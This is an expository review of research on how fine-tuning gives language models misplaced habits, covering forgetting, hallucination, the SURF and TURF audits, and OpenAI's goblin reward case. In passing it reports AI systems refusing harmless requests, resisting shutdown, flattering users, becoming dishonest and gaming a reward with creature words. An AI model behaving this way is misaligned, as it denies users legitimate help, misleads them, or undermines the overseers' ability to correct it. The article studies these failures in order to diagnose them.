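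Wang and colleagues then separated the format from the rest of the task. They first trained only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input, and kept the model's weights fixed. Next they froze the soft prompt and trained the weights with it attached. When they removed it for other tasks, the model scored 17.6% on trivia, the same as before training, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had lowered the score to 0.2%. With the soft prompt attached, the model did slightly better on the sentence pairs than the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Training the soft prompt and weights together lowered the trivia score to below 1%.

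This is good evidence that the format caused most of the loss on trivia, since the model could learn to judge sentence pairs without it. The format didn't explain every loss, because the German translation score still fell from 4.0 to 2.0. A dataset with only two possible answers is also an extreme case. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) found format specialisation mainly in models trained on classification that then had to generate text. The effect is probably weaker for instruction-tuning datasets, which contain many formats.

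A model can also appear to forget when the old and new tasks have the same format. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

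To check whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the second half returned to nearly 100% when they did this during the first 150 steps of the run, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to those questions, so the model must have stored them throughout. They call this reversible decline "spurious forgetting".

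They also report that training on ten examples lowered a Llama 2 chat model's safety score, based on how rarely it complied with harmful requests, from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original training had survived, because ten refusals might be enough to teach any chat model to refuse.

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that a model's ability to use what it knows often depends on only the first few tokens of its response. If so, giving the model the correct first tokens should restore much of the lost ability.

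If a model has mistaken the task, its answers should make sense for some other task, such as estimating the calories in a meal. Task confusion is a poor explanation if the model recognises an arithmetic problem and sets it up correctly but miscalculates however the prompt is worded.

### Copying length, format and phrasing

A model can also identify the task correctly but still answer in the style of its training data. One of the mathematics models that Tang and colleagues tested solved a polynomial problem but used a capital R, although the prompt asked for lowercase letters only. On a benchmark that pairs problems with instructions like this one, the eight mathematics models got 65% of the answers right, up from 41% for the models they were fine-tuned from, but their instruction-following score fell from 50% to 21%.

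Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, studied how copying the length of training answers can lead a model to invent facts. They fine-tuned every weight of Llama-2-7b on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples with long, expert answers. The model learned to write long answers even on subjects it had little information about. Some answers began correctly and then continued with false details.

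The researchers then had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained another copy of the model on the shortened versions. Four expert evaluators found that this copy invented facts less often. It also scored higher for factual accuracy and helpfulness, though its answers had less depth. Since the instructions were the same, this experiment is fairly direct evidence that a dataset-wide bias towards long answers did harm. However, shortening the answers also removed facts, some of which may have been unfamiliar to the model.

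Ghosh and colleagues also traced false statements to the wording of individual training examples. In an answer about the longest and shortest English words, a model seemed to borrow from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The evaluators linked 87% of 1,000 invented phrases to training examples, but only 14% of 500 for models tuned with LoRA.

This borrowing is closer to memorisation than to a dataset-wide bias. The evidence for it is weaker, because the evaluators judged the links by looking for examples about similar concepts. A stronger test would be to remove those examples, retrain the model and check whether the false phrase disappears.

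Fine-tuning on short answers can weaken a model's step-by-step reasoning. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions. Except in the mathematics data, the training answers contained no reasoning steps. When the researchers then asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy on GSM8K fell for all three, and the smaller Llama model declined most across the four test sets. In one medical example, it repeated, step after step, that the patient had eye pain and needed immediate attention, without getting closer to a diagnosis.

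They also tested whether the written steps affected the answer by cutting the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and asking for an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the remaining steps probably had little influence on it. Llama's answers generally stayed the same more often after it was trained on the commonsense data or one of the medical sets, as one would expect if the model had learned to go straight from question to answer.

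Missing reasoning steps in the training data probably aren't the whole explanation, because Lobo and colleagues report that fine-tuning on reasoning tasks also generally lowered performance. Researchers could test the effect of missing steps by training two copies of a model on the same questions and final answers, with reasoning steps included for only one copy. If both copies got equally worse at reasoning, the missing steps would not be the cause.

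Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, looked for such effects across many pairs of tasks. They used LoRA to train separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, on different datasets, then tested each copy on ten tasks. The original model scored 9.8% on GSM8K, the copy trained on Goat, a dataset of arithmetic with short answers, scored 13.4%, and the copy trained on code scored 19.2%. The code dataset's answers were closer in length to those in GSM8K, and Krishna and colleagues suggest this helped.

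They conclude that hidden properties such as length often matter more than how similar two datasets look. Their results only partly support this, because the largest gain on GSM8K, to 45.0%, came from MetaMath, a dataset of mathematics problems that resembles GSM8K in both subject and answer length. Code also differs from arithmetic in many ways besides length, such as how it breaks a problem into parts.

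Their experiment on class balance is cleaner. They trained one copy on customer reviews from Flipkart, an online shop, of which 81% were positive and 14% negative. For another copy, they raised the share of negative reviews to about 50%. Both copies learned the same task, but they did very differently on other datasets:

| Training data | Sentiment of film reviews | Detecting toxic text |
|---|---|---|
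| None (original model) | 51.5% | 38.5% |
| Flipkart, mostly positive | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| Flipkart, half negative | 57.8% | 50.1% |

Balancing the data improved results on one task and worsened them on the other. Both copies labelled too many film reviews as negative, and the balanced copy did so more often. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the models had associated length with the label, because Flipkart's negative reviews were longer than its positive ones. A copy trained on natural language inference scored 5.9% on the Flipkart reviews, compared with 63.6% for the original model. About 5% of the reviews are neutral, so this copy may have kept answering "neutral", which is one of the labels in its training data.

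### Weight changes that didn't help

Fine-tuning can also damage an ability without teaching the model any recognisable habit. The model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that slightly improves predictions on one dataset may impair another ability. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* by undoing part of the training.

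Researchers sorted facts from Wikipedia by how often the base model already completed them correctly, then fine-tuned five Llama models on questions about facts from each group. The models did best after training on 240 examples. The paper's main result is that training on 1,920 examples made performance up to 14% worse, but this compares different kinds of facts. The 240 examples were facts that Llama-3-8B completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time, while the 1,920 were facts that it never got right. When both datasets contained only facts that it never got right, accuracy was 8.9 percentage points lower with the larger one.

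The researchers then took the weights that had changed most and restored their original values. This is what happened to the model trained on 1,920 facts that it had never got right:

| Weights restored | Share of total change undone | Accuracy on topics in the training data | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 71% | 46.7% | 50.8% |
| 20% | 92% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
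| 40% | 96% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Undoing most of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights raised accuracy by about ten points on the topics in the training data and by five on other topics. Accuracy on the training examples also improved, which means many of the changes weren't helping the model fit its training data. In a separate test on GSM8K, restoring 10% of the weights raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.6%, but restoring weights didn't clearly help with summarising news articles.

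The collapse at 60% probably happened because the model had lost what fine-tuning taught it about answering questions in the expected form, not because it had lost the facts. Its weights were by then almost identical to the parent's, and the parent had correctly completed many of the same facts when they appeared as unfinished sentences. If so, some of the smallest changes to the weights were essential. For two of the other four kinds of training data, restoring only 40% of the weights lowered accuracy on the training topics to 22% or less.

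These results show that much of the training was unnecessary, but not that particular weight changes interfered with particular skills. Restoring the most-changed weights also moves the whole model closer to the original model, much as a shorter training run would. To test whether this explains the improvement, researchers could instead shrink every weight change by the same proportion, until the total change equals what remains after restoring the most-changed weights. If this helped just as much, the size of the overall change would matter more than which weights had moved.

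### Training on unfamiliar facts

The facts that did the most damage in that study were ones the parent model had never got right. This may be partly because their answers contain improbable tokens, which produce large gradients. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) investigated another possibility, that such examples teach a model to give answers it has no basis for. If the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" isn't in the model's weights, training it to reply "Hubbard County" may teach it to name a place whether or not it knows the answer.

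The researchers worked with a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training example, and including the unknown facts lowered its test accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test when training stopped early and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between those two points, its accuracy on the questions that the model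 before fine-tuning had answered most reliably fell from 96% to 56%.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half of the training facts are unknown and the model has learned a tenth of those, so U is 0.05. Learning the rest raises U to 0.5 and lowers predicted accuracy by 3.7 points. When half of the facts in a dataset were unknown, measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and 50 passes through the data.

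The harm extended to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, learning unknown answers about where places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. Training only on the best-known facts gave a lower score with early stopping (40.5%) than training on facts that the parent model got right only some of the time (43.6%).

To test this explanation more directly, the researchers replaced the answers to all unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer was 61.8% both with early stopping and after 50 passes. With the original answers, accuracy had dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%. The new labels prevented most of the damage from long training, which suggests that the unknown answers had caused it.

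The 61.8% isn't directly comparable with the 43.0%, because the relabelled model declined to answer about four in ten questions. With early stopping, it answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, fewer than the model with the original labels. It had become more cautious, but it also withheld some correct answers.

Ye and colleagues found similar harm in other models, and their results suggest that it doesn't require 50 passes. After one pass through 1,920 unknown facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% on the training topics, compared with 57.5% after the same number of partly known facts. The harm also appeared in the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 40.8% and 54.9%, respectively.

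The wrong answers may have more than one cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two earlier findings. Kang and colleagues found that models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way their training data responded to unfamiliar examples, which fits a learned habit of guessing. Sun and colleagues found that training a model on new facts makes the answer words more probable even in unrelated contexts. The model might then reply "Hubbard County" to a question about somewhere else. Researchers could distinguish these causes by checking whether wrong answers repeat answers from the training data.

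All of these experiments used short factual questions, so they don't show that training on unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at following instructions or reasoning. An invented fact in a calculation would still make the result wrong.

### Is the ability erased or only unused?

Like a benchmark score, a test that brings in the parent can't show whether the fine-tuned model still has an ability. In Tang and colleagues' remedy, the parent writes the final answer, and in Ye and colleagues' experiment, the restored weights come from the parent. The test has to use the fine-tuned model itself:

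| Test | Result that suggests the ability is unused | Result that suggests it is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the prompt, for example by translating it or supplying the first words of the answer | The model succeeds | None, because another prompt might still work |
| Retrain on half of the old facts and test on the other half | Accuracy on the other half recovers | Accuracy on the other half stays low |
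| Retrain on a skill, alongside a similar model that never had it | The fine-tuned model relearns it much faster | Both models learn it at about the same speed |

The prompt test is the easiest to run, and a success is convincing as long as the new prompt doesn't give away the answer. Including worked examples is riskier than translating the prompt because the model might learn the task from them.

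The second test is stronger for facts, because nobody can work out one invented person's birthday from another's. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 96% suggests that the model had lost at most about 4% of the facts, and the retraining may have caused some of that loss. Skills like arithmetic need the third test, because practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others, whether or not it could solve them before.

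For the nutrition models, researchers could start by sending the non-food queries without the nutrition template. If the models then responded normally, the template had probably been triggering the habit. If they still estimated nutrients, researchers could retrain them to recognise one kind of non-food query, such as requests for poems, and test them on other kinds. The comparison model would need to have never learned to tell food from other subjects, and such a model is hard to find among those trained on general text. A copy of the parent trained only to estimate nutrients for every input would be unsuitable because it would start with that ability.

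## What have audits of released models found?

The source of the habit in Tang and colleagues' nutrition models was obvious, because the researchers had just trained them on 40,000 meal descriptions. Companies usually train the assistants they release on many datasets, each written for a different purpose, and a misplaced behaviour could come from any of them or from how they combine. Murray and colleagues call this problem "chunky post-training". One chunk of data might teach a model to correct false claims, and another to write code. Each chunk contains many examples of its behaviour but few that show where the behaviour should stop, so the model may learn to use tone, layout or phrasing to decide when to apply it.

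When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently compute the sum, but something about the question had triggered a tendency to correct the user.

### How SURF searches for misplaced behaviour

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) looks for prompts that trigger a given behaviour where it doesn't belong. It needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

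The auditor starts with a rubric that describes the failure. The rubric for wrongly contradicting users, for example, treats denying that John F. Kennedy was assassinated as severe, and answering "Is the Earth round?" with a lecture on oblate spheroids as moderate. SURF also needs a stock of attributes, which are short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the SFT prompts of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. The search then repeats five steps:

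1. For each of about 360 new prompts, SURF draws up to five attributes. In the first round, all attributes are equally likely.
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all the drawn attributes.
3. The audited model answers it.
4. Another language model scores the answer from 0 to 100 against the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far and makes their attributes more likely in the next round.

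An attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that used it. Suppose two kept prompts ask about inventions and score 90 and 80, and a third is in Russian and scores 60. The invention attribute has a weight of 170 and the Russian one has a weight of 60, so the next round will draw the invention attribute almost three times as often. The scores usually levelled off within 5 to 15 rounds. Separate runs tended to settle on different kinds of prompt, so the researchers typically ran 15 in parallel.

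McCoy and colleagues had to guess a shortcut before they could build HANS. SURF requires the auditor to name the unwanted behaviour, but not the cue that triggers it. The search can miss cues that are unlike any attribute in its set, and it won't find a behaviour that nobody wrote a rubric for.

### Results for Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok

Murray and colleagues searched for five misplaced behaviours in six commercial models and Tülu 3. The table shows the percentage of each search's 75 final outputs that broke the rubric:

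| Misplaced behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs, such as distress | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Contradicting a user who is right | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
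| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |

These percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. At the usual settings, 15 runs of 5 to 15 rounds would try between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, and the percentages cover only the 75 highest-scoring outputs. A figure of 100% for refusals means the search found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, which could be less than 0.3% of the prompts tried. Those prompts were also increasingly designed to cause refusals.

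A low figure can also result from a search that didn't work well. Murray and colleagues raise this possibility for mathematics. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for unneeded code, yet one of their examples shows it turning a list of suggestions, such as reading a book if it rains, into a Python program.

In other examples, Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary web function because the function names included "invoice" and "voucher". Opus 4.5 mistook a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room for a riddle, and answered that the boy was a donkey. All of these behaviours would be normal in other contexts.

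To check that the failures weren't flukes, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. Failure rates were typically in the tens of percent, except in the mathematics search, and rewording lowered them only slightly. A user who happened to send such a prompt would therefore often see the failure, but the test doesn't measure how many users send one.

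Haiku's arithmetic habit persisted with many rewordings of the question but disappeared with others. Over 20 attempts at each wording, it answered "no" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording, and they couldn't look for one in the training data because Anthropic hasn't published it.

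Most of these tests also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, SURF found far fewer failures, and the failures it did find were harder to reproduce. People using the Claude app would therefore probably see fewer failures than the table suggests. The detailed instructions may have helped, but simply having more text before the conversation may have helped too. In a separate test, Tülu 3 wrongly denied true facts less often after almost any earlier exchange, including one in which the assistant contradicted the user.

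### How TURF looks for the cause

Ai2 has released all of Tülu 3's training data, so Murray and colleagues could search it for the source of the model's failures. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), starts with a bad answer and finds training examples with similar answers. It then checks what the prompts in those examples have in common.

Before any tracing, a language model describes every training example with ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response. TURF converts each attribute to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. To trace a failure, it then takes these steps:

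1. One language model lists ten attributes of the bad answer without seeing the rubric. This stops it from simply restating the complaint, for example by writing that the answer "didn't follow instructions".
2. A second model, which does see the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
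4. It counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs in the examples they came from.
5. It matches the attributes of the failing prompt to their nearest clusters. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

A model might answer "Explain mergesort in 10 words or less, no code" with a long program. In the paper's illustration, 847 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 from prompts that mentioned Python and three from prompts in Korean. The suspected trigger is therefore the programming concept, which led the model to write code despite the instruction not to.

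TURF's count doesn't account for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. If half of all training prompts were polite, roughly 500 of any 1,000 matches would be polite too, and politeness might look like the cause of an unrelated habit. Gardner and colleagues' z-test avoids this by comparing each count with the number expected by chance. A feature with a high TURF count is best treated as a possible cause that still needs checking.

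### What Tülu 3 learned by accident

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in answer to formally worded questions about subjects other than coding, including language. TURF linked the code to prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The invented customer-service data had a similar link between formal wording and refunds.

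A small set of examples can have a wide effect. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 SFT examples, or 0.02%, train it to name Ai2 as its creator, but it sometimes also names Ai2 as the creator of other companies' models. A TURF search for the source returned 1,000 matches, of which 212 came from prompts about who created an AI model, close to the total number of such prompts in the data. Tülu 3's parent, Llama 3.1, was trained on text up to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so its training data probably included the right answer for at least one competitor. A random tenth of the SFT data would contain only about 22 of the identity examples, so held-out loss wouldn't have exposed the problem.

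Other habits came from even fewer examples, or from plainly poor ones. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, apparently because several training examples refuse to give technical details of that phone. About 8% of the time, it also answered some simple questions with short stories. The training data contain many such answers, including a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure" given to a parent who asked how to encourage a child to read. In Malay and Indonesian, the model gave unusually short answers. When asked in English how many planets there are, it named all eight and explained what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number.

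Later training didn't reliably remove such habits. Tülu 3 goes through SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning, and Ai2 has released the model from each stage. Murray and colleagues measured three habits across these stages and found that they sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, unpredictably, but generally didn't disappear. The models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same SFT data, all learned the three habits, though the smallest did so most consistently.

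### Two tests of lost accuracy

Crediting Claude to the wrong company is an isolated error, but some of Tülu 3's habits made it worse at mathematics and reasoning. One of these habits involves NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset that makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets, and 65% of its responses use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to invent the program's output.

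Murray and colleagues took problems from MetaMathQA, another mathematics dataset, and added LaTeX without changing their meaning, for example by putting dollar signs around the numbers. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. The habit had persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers, possibly because few problems in that stage triggered it or because the invented results were right often enough.

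The second test involves training examples that ask the model to extract information from a passage. Their prompts often ask for a one-word answer and have a recognisable style, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and headings such as "Context:". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench in this style, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word without any working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change barely affected the answer length or accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B.

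The comparison with Qwen2-7B suggests that the rewritten questions weren't much harder in themselves. It can't show that the extraction examples caused the drop, because the two models also differ in pre-training and the rest of their tuning. A more direct test would compare Tülu 3 with a copy trained on the same data without those examples.

In both tests, the same model did better when the problem was worded differently, so it still had the ability but wasn't using it. Kotha and colleagues described this kind of task confusion, but here it appears in a general assistant trained on a broad mixture of data. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on whether the benchmark's layout resembles that of a training dataset. Neither test compared Tülu 3 with its parent, so the 14% doesn't measure alignment tax. Tülu 3 could have had this weakness and still improved on its parent on questions in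 their usual wording.

### Retraining with different data

Adding LaTeX to a prompt can show that LaTeX triggers a habit, but not which training data caused the habit. To investigate the cause, Murray and colleagues changed the SFT data for two habits and trained new models.

One of Tülu 3's datasets, CoCoNot, contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, for example when a question has a false premise. About 250 of them ask about inventions, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the response denies the claim. Tülu 3 learned to also deny true claims in questions of this form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. If every such question in the data has a false premise, a model can predict all the denials without checking who invented what.

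The researchers varied the number of these examples and added different numbers of questions about real inventions, paired with ordinary answers. Using fewer of these examples or more questions about real inventions made the new models less likely to deny true claims. All versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the improvement didn't come from teaching the models to accept whatever a question assumed.

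Models trained without the rest of CoCoNot denied fewer true inventions at each number of false-invention examples tested. The rest of the dataset, which teaches models to push back more generally, had apparently made them more likely to deny inventions. Inspecting only the 250 invention questions would therefore have missed part of the cause.

The second habit, a harmless one, is that Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct." The phrase occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those whose prompts have parts numbered 1 and 2. Models trained without the phrase never used it, so it didn't come from pre-training. When the researchers mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often the new models used it depended on the mixture, which suggests they had learned roughly how common the phrase was rather than an all-or-nothing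 rule.

These experiments are good evidence that the training data caused the behaviour, because the researchers changed the data and the behaviour changed with it. They tested only two habits this way, so the explanations for the code, the invented SymPy output and the short answers to logic questions still rest on correlations in the training data. The retraining also stopped before reinforcement learning, which can strengthen or weaken what a model learned in SFT.

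The retraining experiment also didn't measure accuracy on mathematics or reasoning, so it doesn't directly show that a dataset-wide bias reduces general ability. One way to test this would be to rewrite NuminaMath's solutions without SymPy, retrain the model and check whether LaTeX still lowers its accuracy. The problems and final answers would stay the same, so any improvement would probably come from removing SymPy.

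### Evidence on newer models

Developers have replaced most of the commercial models in that audit, and there is less evidence about their successors. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research, company documents and user reports on eight developers' models up to 1 October 2026, and found that comparable measurements for the newest releases "remain sparse". Most of the controlled studies tested older models, while reports on current ones were mainly individual impressions, often without the full prompts and answers.

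One of the few figures for a recent model comes from Anthropic's tests for sycophancy, which it defines as excessive, unrequested praise, agreement or apology. In about 4,000 automated investigations per model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Wu and colleagues caution that such scores, like SURF's percentages, don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday conversations. The scores also don't show which training data, if any, caused it.

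*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, though nothing about the data had looked risky. Anthropic left that part of the training out of the next version, Opus 4.8.

The same study tested whether experts could have spotted such a problem by reading the data. It used automated searches to produce 6,575 small datasets, typically of about 150 examples, that each caused at least one of eight unexpected behaviours in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One dataset consisted of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. For 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick, from a list of eight behaviours, one that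 the data would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. That figure overstates how well it understood the data, because it often answered that the data would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the datasets. It named the behaviour the search had targeted in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for the human experts and 12.5% for guessing. The datasets were artificial and small, their effects were often modest, and some effects didn't recur when the researchers repeated the training. Still, the results suggest that reading a dataset is a poor substitute for testing the model trained on it.

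### How goblins spread through GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's GPT-5 models came to often use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but such references became more common with GPT-5.4.

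ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The system prompt explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that this reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The reward was meant to encourage playful metaphors, but creature words had become a shortcut to a high score.

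OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also became more common without it. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases during training, though the frequencies themselves could still be very different. For example, mentions might have doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 without it.

Developers often put a model's own outputs into SFT data for later training. This could strengthen the habit, because a word that one reward has favoured can become a dataset artefact in the next round. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

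OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

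The timing and the reward comparison make OpenAI's explanation convincing, although the company doesn't report training a copy of the model without the reward. It also doesn't say how much of the spread came directly from reinforcement learning and how much from the reused answers. The case shows a word-level bias spreading beyond the context in which training rewarded it, but it doesn't show a loss of ability. OpenAI reports no fall in reasoning or instruction-following and notes that the habit hadn't lowered any evaluation score.

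*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of spread in smaller models by fine-tuning them on answers that always contained the word "Goblin", with the same system prompt before every example. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under the same prompt and 39% under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60% and 51%.

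Across 15 system prompts and four habits, habits were generally more confined to their training prompt when the original model represented that prompt very differently from no system prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This may explain why most of the goblin mentions in OpenAI's models occurred with the Nerdy personality, although the training methods differed, since Zhao and colleagues taught the word through supervised fine-tuning and OpenAI had encouraged it through rewards.

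Earlier training also affected how far a later habit spread. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to be sycophantic under particular system prompts, and on average it was 20.7 percentage points more sycophantic with the training prompt than with others. The gap was only 7.4 points when they trained the model to mention goblins, with no system prompt, before training it to be sycophantic. A dataset that teaches a fresh model a habit in only one context may therefore spread that habit more widely in a model already fine-tuned on something else.

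## Can a bias be traced to training examples or read from the weights?

TURF starts from a bad answer, so it can only explain failures that someone has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, is building the method into a product. Other researchers have ranked individual training examples by their suspected influence or looked for biases in the weight changes.

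### Predicting from pairs of responses

The prediction relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) into a short list of active features. Many features match something a person can name, such as bold text or a refusal. Bhalla and colleagues trained one on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, then ran it over Dolci, the preference dataset behind Ai2's Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

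If a feature occurs mostly in preferred responses, training should make it more common. But preferred responses may also be longer and contain more of almost everything, so the method compares each part of the dataset with the rest:

1. It groups features that tend to occur together, so that several narrow refusal features count as one concept.
2. It groups pairs whose two responses, taken together, contain similar concepts. This step ignores which response won, because otherwise the groups would already contain the answer.
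3. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The concept's score is the average over its features.
4. It subtracts the concept's average score outside a group of pairs from its average score inside.

Suppose that in a group of 1,000 pairs about crime fiction, the refusal concept has an average score of −0.30, and in the rest of the dataset it has an average of −0.02. The difference is −0.28, so training should make the model refuse such requests less often. A Welch test then compares the difference with its typical random variation:

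t = difference / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores inside and outside the group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. If both standard deviations are 0.5, t is about −18, much too far from zero to be chance. The method also splits the data in half and keeps only differences with the same sign in both halves. This check is weak because pure noise would pass it half the time.

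A second version groups pairs by their prompts. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones.

### What the method found in Dolci

In some Dolci pairs, the prompt wrapped a harmful request in fiction, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. Bhalla and colleagues predicted that preference tuning would weaken refusals, and on standard tests the tuned model did comply with harmful requests more often than the model it was tuned from. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, also attributes part of the decline in refusals to such pairs, but it relies on Goodfire's experiments.

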